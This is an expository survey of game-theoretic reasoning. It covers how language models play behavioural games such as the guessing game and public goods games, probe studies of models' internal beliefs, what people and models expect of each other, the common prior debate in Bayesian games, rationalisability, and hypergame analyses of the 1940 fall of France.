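Large language models do well at many decisions that involve no opponent. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), most of the models beat people on every test. One test was the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from four decks and must learn which ones pay off over time. The models adjusted faster after each card than people did, and their choices were less random. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, choose the option with the highest expected gain unless told otherwise.

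Better models are not more rational in every respect, though. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several families of models many experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. The large advanced models often answered rationally when asked about beliefs, such as how likely something is, but models' answers to questions about preferences became more like people's as the models became more advanced.

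In the guessing game, recent models seem to guess closer to zero than people do. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Alekseenko and colleagues in which leading models guessed about 18, which is between level 2 and level 3, and people guessed about 37.

Such a number is hard to interpret for two reasons. The game and its solution appear in many textbooks, so a model may repeat a low answer it has seen, without forming any view of the other players. The game also cannot separate the deepest levels, because the guesses for levels 9, 10 and 11 all round to 1. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) addresses the second problem with one new game and three adapted ones, designed so that choices reveal a player's level up to level 10. The new game also helps with the first problem, since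 a model cannot have read its solution.

Teo argues that models retrieve an answer instead of working one out. He tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of freely downloadable models from 2024, in the guessing game and a public goods game. In the public goods game, four players each receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and can put any number of them into a common pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, so the contributor gets back less than they put in, but the group gets 1.6. People typically contribute about half of their tokens at first and less in later rounds, whereas the models' contributions stayed level or rose.

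The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end than when it had one, as theory suggests. But when Teo told them they were in the last round, they did not start keeping their tokens, although nobody could punish them afterwards. He concludes that a model recognises the type of game, adopts a level of reasoning for it, and keeps to that level whatever happens.

This may be true only of the models Teo tested. His paper is a working draft about one family of fairly old models, the largest of which has 32 billion parameters. He also cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso, covering 25 models and 38 games, in which models do stop cooperating in the last round. Models also vary a great deal in how much they cooperate, so someone who knows only that an opponent is an AI can predict very little about how it will play. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*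 (2025) finds models more inclined to cooperate than people, and more similar to one another than people are. In other experiments Teo reviews, models trained to reason step by step contribute less to a common pot.

### From observation to belief to action

A model can play badly because it misjudges its opponent, or because it judges the opponent correctly but chooses the wrong action. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tried to separate these two causes by examining the internals of three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B.

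In the simplest game, a model plays several rounds against an opponent that follows a fixed pattern, such as choosing A 70% of the time. The model sees the payoffs and all earlier moves, but not the pattern. The other games are a form of poker with hidden cards and The Chameleon, a party game in which one player does not know the secret word and has to bluff. Each game has a hidden fact that a player would want to infer.

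A model represents a prompt as long lists of numbers while processing it. Sobotka and colleagues trained a simple statistical tool, called a linear probe, to predict the hidden fact from these numbers just before the model chose its action. They call the probe's prediction the model's internal belief. When they asked the model the same question in words, its answer was less accurate than the probe in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which they had to use a cruder method.

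To check whether the probe was working out the answer by itself, Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple predictor on the moves and payoffs in the prompt. It did nearly as well as the probe on the opponent's pattern, which is close to a count of past moves, but little better than chance on the opponent's type and the game's equilibrium. For those two, the models had therefore worked out something that the moves and payoffs did not show directly.

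These internal beliefs were still fragile. They became less accurate when the answer required several steps of inference, and they were influenced too much by the first and latest rounds. The models' updates also drifted further from Bayes' rule as a game went on. Sobotka and colleagues call this the observation-belief gap.

The models also made poor use of their beliefs, a problem called the belief-action gap. According to the paper, choosing the best action given the decoded beliefs would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games. Writing the beliefs into the prompt made the models follow them more closely but did not reliably improve their play. This was partly because the models tended to prefer the letter labeling one action over the letter labeling the other, regardless of the payoffs.

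The experiment may make the models look worse than they would in practice. The prompt for the repeated game requires a single-letter answer, so the model cannot write out its reasoning first. The three models are also much smaller than the leading ones of 2026. Some of the mistakes may have nothing to do with opponents. In the paper's example prompt, action B gives the model 9.6 or 7.9 points and action A gives it 4.2 or 4.4, so B is better whatever the opponent does, and a model that chooses A has failed to compare the payoffs correctly.

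Still, the gap between internal and stated beliefs matters because asking an AI agent is the obvious way to find out what it believes about another player. In these experiments, the answer was usually less accurate than the information the model already had, and was a poor predictor of what the model would do next.

### What people expect of language models

In April 2024, Barak and Costa-Gomes had students play the guessing game for a £3 prize, first against two other students and later against two language models, ChatGPT and Claude. The students guessed 29 on average against people and 23 against the models, and a difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.004). Half guessed lower against the models than against people, and 38% guessed higher.

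Most of the difference came from students who guessed zero. Three students guessed zero against people, and eleven did against the models. Six of the eleven said they expected the models to reason their way to zero. Four said they expected the models to cooperate, so that everyone would choose the same number and share the prize. The last expected the models to cooperate at least with each other.

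The size of the effect is uncertain, because every student played against people first and may have understood the game better by the time they played against models. In one of the four sessions, the version against people was the first task. Without that session, the difference in averages shrinks to 4 points and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.153). The evidence that students chose zero more often against models is somewhat stronger, at 17% against models and 6% against people (p = 0.066).

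The students were wrong about their opponents. Barak and Costa-Gomes had given the game to ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 two months earlier, and both had answered 50, the guess of a level-0 player. Claude's stated reason was that 50 balanced the risks of guessing too high and too low. ChatGPT's explanation called its strategy the "centipede game", which is a different game.

The mistake cost the students nothing. If two opponents say 50 and a student says x, the winning number is

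(2/3) × (100 + x)/3 = (200 + 2x)/9.

The student wins if this is closer to x than to 50. For a guess below 50, that means it must lie below the midpoint between them:

(200 + 2x)/9 < (x + 50)/2.

Multiplying out gives 400 + 4x < 9x + 450, or x > −10, which is true of every guess the student can make. So any guess below 50 wins. A student who guessed zero because she expected the models to reason perfectly won the whole £3, and a student who guessed 33 because she expected them to choose random numbers won it too. If each had learned only that she had won, she would have had reason to think she was right about the models.

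By the same calculation, whenever two opponents guess the same number, any lower guess wins. If their guesses differ, a student who expects too much of them can lose. Against guesses of 20 and 60, a student who says zero loses to the 20, but one who says 25 wins.

ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 are now very old, and the students' expectations may suit later models better. If both models had guessed 18, the figure Teo cites for leading models, only a guess below 18 would have won, and the students' average guess of 23 would have lost. The students would then have been right to guess lower than they did against people, but most would not have guessed low enough. *Rationality Check!* also gives some support to the expectation of cooperation, although cooperating does not help much in this game because three players who agree on a number only split a fixed prize.

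### What language models expect of people

Language models seem to make a similar mistake about people. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 with a large set of human decisions. The models had to predict what people would choose, or to choose as a person would. In both cases their answers were closer to expected value theory, in which people always take the option with the highest average payoff, than to what people had chosen.

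In a second test, the models had to infer something about people from their decisions, and the models' inferences closely matched those of human participants. People, too, tend to assume that others act rationally when interpreting their behavior. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models have learned how people expect others to behave, rather than how people actually behave. That seems plausible, since the models learn from what people write about one another.

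This finding seems to conflict with the level-k account of the guessing game, in which people expect too little of others, but the tasks are different. People explaining a choice that someone has already made look for a good reason behind it, while people predicting a stranger's guess may just think of a number in the middle. Liu and colleagues studied individual decisions, which leaves open what models expect of people in games.

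The newer evidence about games is more limited. Guesses of 18 from models and 37 from people are consistent with models overestimating how deeply people reason. But the guesses are evidence of this only if the models thought they were playing against people and did not take the answer from a textbook. A news article by Priyadarshini, *AI models like ChatGPT and Claude overestimate how smart humans really are*, describes a recent study that found the same error in strategic situations.

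In the guessing game, slightly overestimating how far the other players reason does little harm. If their average guess is 36.7, as it was in Nagel's experiment, the winning number is two-thirds of that, about 24.5. A player who follows a model's advice and guesses 18 is off by 6.5, which is closer than a player who reasons one step from 50, guesses 33.3 and is off by 8.8. But if the model gives the textbook solution of zero, a player who follows it is off by 24.5.

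The harm can be greater when two players need to coordinate. In the electronic mail game, perfect reasoners choose A however many confirmations arrive. Suppose an LLM agent takes Joanna's place on a special day. After fifty confirmations, a human Lizzi may well choose B. If the agent expects her to follow the argument through all fifty steps, it chooses A. Lizzi then gets −4 and the agent gets 0, whereas each would have got 2 if the agent had also chosen B.

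## Can a Bayesian game represent players who are wrong about each other?

Models of limited reasoning assume that everyone sees the same game. Bayesian games drop that assumption. Economists use them to study players who are unsure of one another's payoffs, but Bayesian games can also describe players who are mistaken. In the usual version, however, players share a correct prior, so they guess wrong about one another only by chance, and everyone has already taken that possibility into account.

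### How Harsanyi turned an unknown game into a known one

Suppose two firms compete on price and neither knows the other's costs. The price the first firm should charge depends on the endless series of expectations described earlier, beginning with what it expects the second firm's costs to be. Harsanyi thought this series was the main reason game theorists had made so little progress with incomplete information. His construction removes the need to write it down.

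Harsanyi began by putting everything a firm knows privately into a single description, its type. The type covers the firm's costs and finances and its beliefs about the other firm. Each firm knows its own type and has a probability distribution over the other's. He then assumed that both firms start from the same distribution over pairs of types, the common prior, and that each firm gets its beliefs by updating that prior on its own type.

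This let him replace the original situation with a game that starts with a lottery. Chance draws a pair of types from the common prior, each firm sees only its own type, and then both set their prices. Both firms know the odds of the lottery, so they are no longer unsure of the rules. They are unsure only about the part of chance's move they did not see, just as card players are unsure about each other's hands. A strategy now specifies an action for each type a player might have. In a Bayesian equilibrium, each type's action is a best response to the other player's strategy, given that type's beliefs about the other player's type.

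The lottery can be hypothetical. Harsanyi suggested imagining that each player is drawn from a population of possible players with different payoffs and beliefs. The prior is then the belief that an outside observer would hold if they knew everything that all the players know but nothing that only some of them know.

Mertens and Zamir showed in 1985 that a single type can hold an endless series of beliefs. They defined the type as the whole series: a belief about the payoffs, then a belief about the payoffs and the others' beliefs about them, and so on. The only requirements are that the levels be consistent with one another and that this consistency be common knowledge. Each such series then corresponds to exactly one probability distribution over the payoffs and the other players' series. The set of all these series is called the universal type space. It contains a type for any player with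 coherent beliefs, however wrong they are, but it does not guarantee a common prior, which remains a separate assumption.

### When cooperation survives doubt

Given their true payoffs, Row and Column would each rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit one. We call a player with these payoffs cooperative and a player with prisoner's dilemma payoffs an exploiter. Suppose each player is independently an exploiter with probability q, and this is common knowledge.

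Exploiters always defect. If cooperative players cooperate, a cooperative Row meets a cooperator with probability 1 − q. As in the original game, cooperating is at least as good as defecting if this probability is at least one half:

1 − q ≥ 1/2, or q ≤ 1/2.

So when q is at most one half, there is an equilibrium in which cooperative players cooperate, as well as one in which everyone defects. When q is above one half, everyone defects.

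Now let q be 0.6. Two cooperative players meet, both defect, and each gets 1 instead of 4. This could happen because 60% of players really are exploiters and these two were unlucky. It could also happen because there are no exploiters and everyone wrongly believes that there are. The players have a common prior in both cases, but in the second it is false.

| | 60% are exploiters | Nobody is an exploiter |
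|---|---|---|
| Chance a player gives to meeting an exploiter | 60% | 60% |
| What everyone does | Defects | Defects |
| Pairs in which both are cooperative | 16% | 100% |
| Opponents who turn out to be exploiters, if payoffs come to light | 60% | None |

Players who see only moves and their own payoffs cannot tell which population they are in, because everyone in both populations defects and gets 1. If they could also see their opponents' payoffs after each game, they would soon know. In a population where 60% of players are exploiters, the chance of meeting ten cooperative opponents in a row is about 1 in 10,000.

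Harsanyi distinguished a player's subjective probabilities from long-run frequencies, and often treated the probabilities as estimates of the frequencies. Players act the same way whether those estimates are right or wrong, so their accuracy doesn't affect his predictions. It does matter to anyone who wants to help the players, because publishing the true share of exploiters would make cooperation possible in the population without exploiters but change nothing in the other population.

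A correct common prior also limits how often both players can be wrong, even if their types are correlated. Suppose a cooperative Row correctly believes there is a 60% chance that Column is an exploiter. Then for every 4 meetings between a cooperative Row and a cooperative Column, there must be 6 between a cooperative Row and an exploiter. If a cooperative Column has the same correct belief about Row, there must be another 6 between a cooperative Column and an exploiter. Both players are therefore cooperative, and wrong about each other, in at most 4 of every 16 meetings. If each is 99% sure that the other is an exploiter, the limit is 1 in 199.

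When Row and Column are both certain, as they were at the start, the limit is zero. A Bayesian game can still describe them if each player has a cooperative type, which is certain that the other is an exploiter, and an exploiter type, which is certain that the other is cooperative. These beliefs even have a common prior, which gives probability one half to each of the two pairs with one cooperative player and one exploiter. But this prior gives zero probability to two cooperative players meeting, which is what has happened here.

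### The dispute over the common prior

Harsanyi (1968), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, Part III*, called a game consistent if a common prior exists and inconsistent otherwise. He argued for using consistent games unless there is a special reason not to. The usual defence is that rational people can disagree only if they have seen different things.

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists assume that people have the same prior beliefs when they would never assume that people have the same tastes. The standard theory of choice under uncertainty derives both a person's probabilities and her preferences from her choices. Critics also point out that people openly disagree all the time, which the agreement theorem rules out for people with a common prior.

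In *Why Common Priors*, Hanson (2001) defends the common prior assumption by asking where priors come from. If two people each believe they could just as easily have been given the other's priors, their priors must be the same. People with different priors therefore can't both believe this, and many people don't. Someone raised in one religion may well think that her upbringing brought her closer to the truth than another would have.

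Another objection is that the common prior assumption may have no meaning. Aumann claimed in 1987 that correlated equilibrium is "an unavoidable consequence" of the Bayesian view. In a correlated equilibrium, players act as if a mediator had randomly drawn a combination of actions and privately told each player their part, and no player gains by disobeying. Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, replied that this does not follow on either reading of the model. If types only describe what players believe now, there was no earlier stage at which they could have shared a prior. If there was such a stage, players must have had beliefs then about their own future actions, which Gul considers problematic and not Bayesian.

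Aumann defended the assumption in a reply the same year. Several economists, including Bonanno and Nehring (1996) in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, worked out how to detect a common prior in people's current beliefs, which gives one answer to Gul. With finitely many possibilities, two people lack a common prior exactly when there is a bet that each expects to profit from and it is common knowledge that they both do.

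In the card example, she puts the chance of a heart at a quarter and he puts it at a half. Suppose she sells him a ticket for 37.5 pence that pays £1 if the card is a heart. Each expects to gain 12.5 pence. If he only has a hunch, she learns nothing about the card from his eagerness to buy, and she is happy to sell. But if she knows that he has glimpsed the card's colour, she infers from his eagerness that the card is red, and she refuses.

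This gives the assumption a meaning but doesn't show that it is true. The assumption is also hard to refute by asking people what they believe. Lipman proved in *Approximately Common Priors* (1995) that if both people consider the same things possible, their beliefs up to any finite level are compatible with a common prior. The betting test avoids this problem only because it relies on common knowledge, which covers every level.

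### Why equilibrium is hard to justify without it

*Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* stresses that dropping the common prior still leaves limits on what can happen. For Row and Column, it does not change the possible equilibria. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (2004), in *Learning to Play Bayesian Games*, show that this is true of any two-player game in which players know their own payoffs from each combination of actions. Suppose Row thinks that Column is an exploiter with probability 0.6, and Column thinks that Row is one with probability 0.3. Each player knows its own type, so the prior odds of that type don't affect its choice. A common prior with these same two probabilities, and with the types independent, therefore leads to the same choices.

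With three players, different priors can matter. In an example from the same paper, chance picks left or right, and only one player, the leader, sees which. The leader earns 1 by choosing the same side and nothing otherwise. Two followers can each take a sure 0.75 or bet on the leader's choice, which pays 1 if they are right. The first follower can bet only on left, and the second only on right. The two sides are equally likely, but the first follower thinks left has a probability of 0.9, and the second thinks the same of right. Both know that the leader will match the side that chance picks, so each expects 0.9 from the bet and takes it.

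This is a Nash equilibrium with different priors, and no common prior would make both followers bet. But it is hard to see how they could have learned the leader's strategy. If they had watched the leader play, they would have seen left about half the time and taken the sure 0.75. The equilibrium requires them to know what the leader does in each case without knowing how often each case comes up.

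Dekel and colleagues conclude that equilibrium without a common prior needs very special assumptions if players are to reach it by learning, because experience that teaches players each other's strategies usually corrects their priors too. They agree that some situations are better modelled without a common prior, and do not defend the assumption itself. They are also unconvinced that players would reach an equilibrium by reasoning, since a game may have several equilibria and finding one can take a great deal of information and computation.

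The same problem arises with AI systems. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, model a person testing an AI system that misunderstands what the test is for. They drop the common prior and argue that the usual equilibria are then often unrealistic because those equilibria violate common knowledge of rationality.

### What rationalisability offers instead

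Rationalisability requires less of the players. To apply it to a Bayesian game, an analyst starts with every action of every type. The analyst removes an action if it is not a best response to any belief the type could have about what the others will do, holding fixed what the type believes about payoffs and about the others' types. The analyst then repeats this, allowing each type to expect only actions that remain. The actions that are never removed are rationalisable. Game theorists call this version interim correlated rationalisability.

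The players must be rational and have common belief in one another's rationality, but they don't need to share a prior or guess anyone's strategy correctly. A player's rationalisable strategies depend only on that player's own payoffs and beliefs, so the method works equally well whether the player is unlucky or mistaken.

In the example with q, the first round removes cooperation for exploiters. A cooperative Row can then expect cooperation with probability at most 1 − q. If q is above one half, the second round removes cooperation for Row as well, leaving only defection. If q is at most one half, Row can reasonably cooperate or defect. This prediction is weak, but Row's beliefs may not justify a stronger one.

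### Doubts at the fiftieth level

Even this prediction can depend on beliefs that nobody could measure. In a series of cooperative players, player 0 thinks her opponent is probably an exploiter, so she defects. Player 1 is sure that his opponent is exactly like player 0, so he expects defection and defects too. Player 2 is sure that her opponent is exactly like player 1, and so on. Player 50 is sure that her opponent is cooperative, sure that he is sure that she is, and so on for fifty levels, but her only rationalisable action is still to defect.

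If player 0 instead believes that her opponent would gain by cooperating whatever she does, she cooperates, so player 1 cooperates, and so does everyone after him. The two versions of player 50 therefore choose opposite actions, even though their beliefs are the same for fifty levels.

Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, proved that this happens very generally. For any type in a finite model, any action rationalisable for that type, and any finite number of belief levels, there is another type with almost the same beliefs up to that level for whom the action is the only rationalisable one. It remains the only one if the new type's beliefs also change slightly.

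This is a problem for economists who use an extra rule to choose among equilibria, such as picking the one that is best for everyone. If Row's and Column's payoffs are common knowledge, that rule predicts cooperation. But it must predict defection for the first version of player 50, whose beliefs match the common-knowledge case for fifty levels. Weinstein and Yildiz conclude that a prediction is safe from such changes only if it holds for every rationalisable action.

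Adding a little realistic uncertainty does not settle which action the players will choose. Carlsson and van Damme showed in 1993 that if both players get slightly inaccurate private readings of the payoffs, usually only one action remains rationalisable, the one that would be better if the other player were equally likely to choose either. For Lizzi and Joanna on a special day, that action is A, while for Row and Column the two actions are exactly equally good by this test. But Morris and Shin later showed that public information about the payoffs can shift the result to either action.

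The theorem makes the strong assumption that, for every action, common knowledge leaves open payoffs that would make it the best choice whatever the others do. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, considers this too demanding in many settings and studies what happens when players have some common knowledge about payoffs. If it is common knowledge in the example that everyone is either cooperative or an exploiter, defecting is always rationalisable, because it is the best response to defection for both types. Small changes in belief can therefore no longer make cooperation the only rationalisable action, though they can still rule it out.

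What counts as a small change also matters. Weinstein and Yildiz compare what players believe at the moment they choose. Kajii and Morris compare whole models, and require unusual payoffs to be unlikely from the start. In an example that Weinstein and Yildiz discuss, small changes of Kajii and Morris's kind can single out the safer action but not the riskier one. Kajii and Morris's approach suits situations that begin with a lottery whose odds everyone knows, but Weinstein and Yildiz think that many situations don't begin that way.

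The difficulty remains when a game is repeated. Weinstein and Yildiz, in *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, show that small changes in belief can then make any feasible payoffs the only rationalisable ones, provided each player gets at least what it could secure alone. Wang (2026), in *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, works out when a similar theorem holds for games in which players move over time.

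All of these results assume that players follow the argument however many steps it takes. In the guessing game, most people seem to take only one or two steps, so a doubt at the fiftieth level is unlikely to affect what they do, though a doubt at the second level easily could. If Row knows Column is cooperative but thinks Column takes Row for an exploiter, Row has a good reason to defect and needs only two steps to see it.

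## What is a hypergame, and how is one solved?

A hypergame gives each player a separate game, whereas a Bayesian game puts all the players' beliefs into one model. The separate games may differ in their options, in their preferences, or even in who is playing. Bennett introduced hypergames in 1977 and added players' beliefs about one another's games in 1980. According to *Modeling Systems of Holding Back as Hypergames* (Sasaki, Hämäläinen and Saarinen, 2015), most research on hypergames since then has come from fields such as operational research and systems engineering.

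Bennett knew Harsanyi's method but thought it described real people badly. He objected that people in a conflict do not use probabilities to work out what their opponents want (reported in *HYPANT*, Brumley 2003). In a basic hypergame, each player is sure that its own view of the game is correct, though it may be wrong. Most hypergames also rank the outcomes from worst to best instead of giving them numerical payoffs. An analyst can often tell that a general would rather lose a battle than a war, but not how strong that preference is.

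### One game per player

Leclerc and Chaib-draa (2002), in *Hypergame Analysis in E-Commerce*, define a hypergame in Bennett's style. For every pair of players i and j, it specifies

- A_ij, the set of actions that i believes j has, and
- R_ij, the ranking of outcomes that i believes j holds.

When i and j are the same player, these are the player's own actions and preferences. Player i's subjective game G_i consists of all the sets and rankings that begin with i, and the hypergame is the collection of these games, H = {G_1, …, G_n}.

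Row and Column, for example, agree about the actions, and each is wrong only about the other's ranking.

Wang, Hipel and Fraser gave the theory a more rigorous form in 1988. In their terms, a player underperceives the game if its version leaves something out, such as an action the opponent has, and overperceives the game if its version contains something that does not exist.

### Who knows that the games differ?

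Wang, Hipel and Fraser also sorted hypergames into levels, which *Hypergame Theory* (Kovach, Gibson and Lamont, 2015) explains. A level-0 hypergame is an ordinary game that everyone sees correctly. At level 1, the players see different games and none of them knows it. Row and Column were at this level when each thought the other was an exploiter.

At level 2, at least one player realises that the others may see a different game. Each player has a hypergame, H_i = {G_i1, …, G_in}, where G_ij is the game that i believes j sees. Suppose Column is cooperative but thinks Row is an exploiter, and Row knows this. Row's hypergame then contains the base game, which Row sees, and the game Row believes Column sees. Row uses the second game to predict that Column will defect, and the first to choose its response.

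At level 3, at least one player realises that another player is aware of the difference. Brumley's example is the Allied landing in France in 1944. The Allies could land in Normandy or at Calais, and the Germans could defend either place. The Allies had spread false evidence that Calais was the target and believed the Germans had accepted it. The Germans did expect a landing at Calais, but they also thought they had fooled the Allies into believing that German forces were defending Normandy. In the game the Germans saw, the Allies would land at Calais and meet a prepared defence. The Allies expected to land in Normandy while the Germans waited at Calais, which is what happened.

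Each level multiplies the number of games by the number of players. Two players need two games at level 1, four at level 2 and eight at level 3. Fraser and Hipel thought it unnecessary to go higher, and Trencsenyi and colleagues also stop at level 3, because people seldom reason further than that.

Definitions of the levels vary. *Hypergame Rationalisability* (Trencsenyi, 2025) defines a level-1 player as one who assumes that the others have the same options and preferences as itself. That would exclude Row, who thinks that Column's preferences differ from its own. The examples below use Wang, Hipel and Fraser's definition, which includes Row.

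### Strong and weak equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium belongs to a single game, so a hypergame needs a rule for combining several games. Trencsenyi distinguishes two. Let NE(G_i) be the set of Nash equilibria of player i's subjective game. A combination of actions a is

- a strong hypergame equilibrium if a is in NE(G_i) for every player i, and
- a weak hypergame equilibrium if, for every player i, NE(G_i) contains some combination in which i plays a_i.

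In a strong equilibrium, the whole outcome is an equilibrium of every player's game. In a weak equilibrium, each player plays its part in some equilibrium of its own game, but different players may be following different equilibria.

Sasaki and colleagues illustrate the difference with a long-married Finnish couple. Husband and wife can each be romantic or carry on as usual. Each likes it best when both are romantic and least when only they are. Each would also rather receive romance without returning it than have none at all. These are the same preferences as Row's and Column's. But each wrongly thinks the other prefers to carry on as usual whatever their spouse does. In both the husband's game and the wife's game, the only equilibrium is that neither is romantic. That outcome is therefore a strong equilibrium, and each sees the other behave as expected.

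Suppose the husband now learns what his wife really wants and assumes that she understands him too. His game then has two equilibria, one in which both are romantic and one in which neither is. Her game still has only the second. If he brings roses and she carries on as usual, they are in a weak equilibrium, because each is playing their part of an equilibrium in their own game. But the outcome is not an equilibrium in either game. He expected her to be romantic too, and she did not expect the roses.

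The names are easy to confuse because Trencsenyi and colleagues call the strong kind a "Hypergame Nash Equilibrium", while Sasaki and colleagues call the weak kind a "hyper Nash equilibrium". A strong equilibrium may not exist, but a weak one always does if there are finitely many players and actions and the players can choose at random. Nash proved that every such game has an equilibrium, so we can find one in the game each player sees, take that player's strategy from it, and combine these strategies into a weak equilibrium.

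Bennett himself proposed simple rules for choosing an action, which Leclerc and Chaib-draa list:

1. If one of your actions is at least as good as the others whatever anyone else does, choose it.
2. If another player has such an action, expect that player to choose it, and respond as well as you can.
3. If there is no conflict and one outcome is everyone's favourite, do your part in it.

Row defects under the second rule because Row thinks Column is always better off defecting. If both saw the base game, the third rule would lead them to cooperate, whereas Nash equilibrium alone doesn't settle whether they do. But the rules don't determine what to do in many games of pure conflict, such as rock-paper-scissors, where no action is always best and no outcome suits everyone.

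Fraser and Hipel analysed hypergames differently. They took each player's preferences from that player's own game, combined them into one new game, and looked for outcomes that no player would want to leave. For Row and Column, this recreates the base game, so joint cooperation counts as a solution even though both will defect. The method is therefore better at finding outcomes that would last if reached than at predicting what the players will choose.

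### Rock-paper-scissors without Scissors

An example from Trencsenyi and colleagues shows how much depends on the level. A rock-paper-scissors player, here called Bob, does not recognise Scissors as a move. His opponent is Ann. A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Bob's payoffs in the game as he sees it are shown below, and Ann's are the negatives of his.

| | Ann plays Rock | Ann plays Paper |
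|---|---|---|
| **Bob plays Rock** | 0 | −1 |
| **Bob plays Paper** | 1 | 0 |

Paper is better for Bob whatever Ann does, and the same goes for Ann in his version of the game. The only equilibrium is that both play Paper, so Bob plays Paper. (Trencsenyi and colleagues print a different ranking for this two-action game, in which both players prefer any tie to any win. That must be a slip, because it contradicts the scoring they give for the full game.)

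Suppose that Ann knows all three moves and assumes that Bob does too. This is a level-1 hypergame. In the full game, the only equilibrium is for both to play each move a third of the time. Against Bob, who always plays Paper, her average payoff is

(1/3)(−1) + (1/3)(0) + (1/3)(1) = 0.

Ann cannot lose on average with this mix, but she gains nothing from Bob's ignorance. If she knows how he sees the game, they are in a level-2 hypergame, and she plays Scissors and gains 1 in every round.

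Bob does not think of Scissors, which is worse for him than being unable to play it. Suppose instead that a rule forbids Bob to play Scissors, and that both players know this. Bob now has to worry that Ann will beat his Paper with Scissors, so he sometimes plays Rock. In equilibrium, he plays Rock a third of the time and Paper two-thirds. Ann's Paper then wins a third of the time and otherwise ties, for an average of 1/3. Her Scissors wins two-thirds of the time and loses a third, which also averages 1/3. She plays Paper two-thirds of the time and Scissors a third, so Bob can't do better by changing how he plays. He loses an average of 1/3 per round under this rule, compared with 1 per round when he has never thought of Scissors and his opponent knows it.

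A model in which Bob lacks Scissors and both players understand the game would therefore underestimate what Ann can gain. The hypergame avoids this error because it records what Ann sees separately from what she thinks Bob sees.

### The fall of France

The best-known hypergame is Bennett and Dando's 1979 model of the German invasion of France in 1940. The French High Command expected an attack either on the Maginot Line (the fortifications along the German border) or further north through Belgium. It dismissed the Ardennes, the hilly forest in between, as too difficult for an attacking army. The Germans attacked through the Ardennes and soon defeated France.

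Trencsenyi reconstructs the two sides' games. In the French game, each side has two options. The numbers are ranks, where higher is better, and Germany's rank comes first.

| | France reinforces the Maginot Line | France reinforces the north |
|---|---|---|
| **Germany attacks the Maginot Line** | 1, 4 | 2, 3 |
| **Germany attacks in the north** | 4, 1 | 3, 2 |

Germany does better by attacking in the north whatever France does (4 rather than 1, or 3 rather than 2). France's best response to an attack in the north is to reinforce the north, which gives it 2 rather than 1. This pair of choices is the only equilibrium, so reinforcing the north was the rational choice in the game that the French saw. Bennett and Dando concluded that they could not fault the French plan on those terms using game theory.

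The German game adds an attack through the Ardennes and a French counter-attack there. Its top left corner is the French game.

| | France reinforces the Maginot Line | France reinforces the north | France counter-attacks in the Ardennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Germany attacks the Maginot Line** | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| **Germany attacks in the north** | 4, 1 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| **Germany attacks through the Ardennes** | 3, 2 | 5, 0 | 2, 3 |

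The ranks in each cell add up to 5, because Bennett and Dando assumed that whatever was good for one side was equally bad for the other. They also assumed that both sides judged the outcomes equally well, so the two sides differ only in the options they see.

If France reinforces the north, Germany's best attack is through the Ardennes, which gives it a payoff of 5. But if France expects that attack, it will counter-attack there, getting 3 rather than 0. Germany then does better by attacking in the north, which gives it 3 rather than 2. France gets 2 if it still plans to counter-attack in the Ardennes and could do no better by switching, so this is an equilibrium, and the only one in which neither side randomizes.

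If we treat the ranks as payoffs and allow random choices, Germany still attacks in the north in every equilibrium, although France can now reinforce the north with a probability of up to one third and counter-attack in the Ardennes otherwise. So the extra option alone does not explain Germany's attack through the Ardennes. If the German commanders had thought that the French saw the same nine cells, they should have expected the French to guard against the surprise.

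The Ardennes attack makes sense only if Germany expects France to reinforce the north. Compared with an attack in the north, it is two ranks better in that case and one rank worse in both of the others. If Germany gives probability p to France reinforcing the north, and we again treat the ranks as payoffs, the Ardennes attack is better when

2p > 1 − p, or p > 1/3.

The exact threshold means little, because ranks do not measure how much better one outcome is than another. But any numbers in the same order give some threshold that Germany's confidence must exceed.

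In a level-2 hypergame, Germany has a good reason for this confidence. It knows that France sees only two options, so it solves the French game and finds that France will go north. Germany's best response is to attack through the Ardennes. Trencsenyi writes that Bennett and Dando's own solution assumes the Germans had intelligence about the French strategy.

Trencsenyi's weak equilibrium represents this less naturally. His program, which searches for games that would explain a given outcome, finds only one German game in which the Ardennes attack is part of an equilibrium, and in that game France can only reinforce the north. If France can also reinforce the Maginot Line, there is no equilibrium in definite actions. France would reinforce the Maginot Line to meet the Ardennes attack, Germany would then attack in the north, France would reinforce the north, and Germany would go back to the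 Ardennes. But the Germans knew that France could reinforce the Maginot Line, so the model has to represent a belief about what France will do as a belief about what France can do. The same problem arises with Ann, whose Scissors is part of an equilibrium in definite actions only if she thinks Paper is Bob's only move.

The study shows that the French decision was consistent with the French view, but not that the view was reasonable. The French knew about the Ardennes and had ruled out an attack there. A hypergame leaves that option out of their table whether they misjudged the terrain or never thought of an attack there, so it can't distinguish the two mistakes. When the analysts decided which options to include, they also knew how the campaign had ended.

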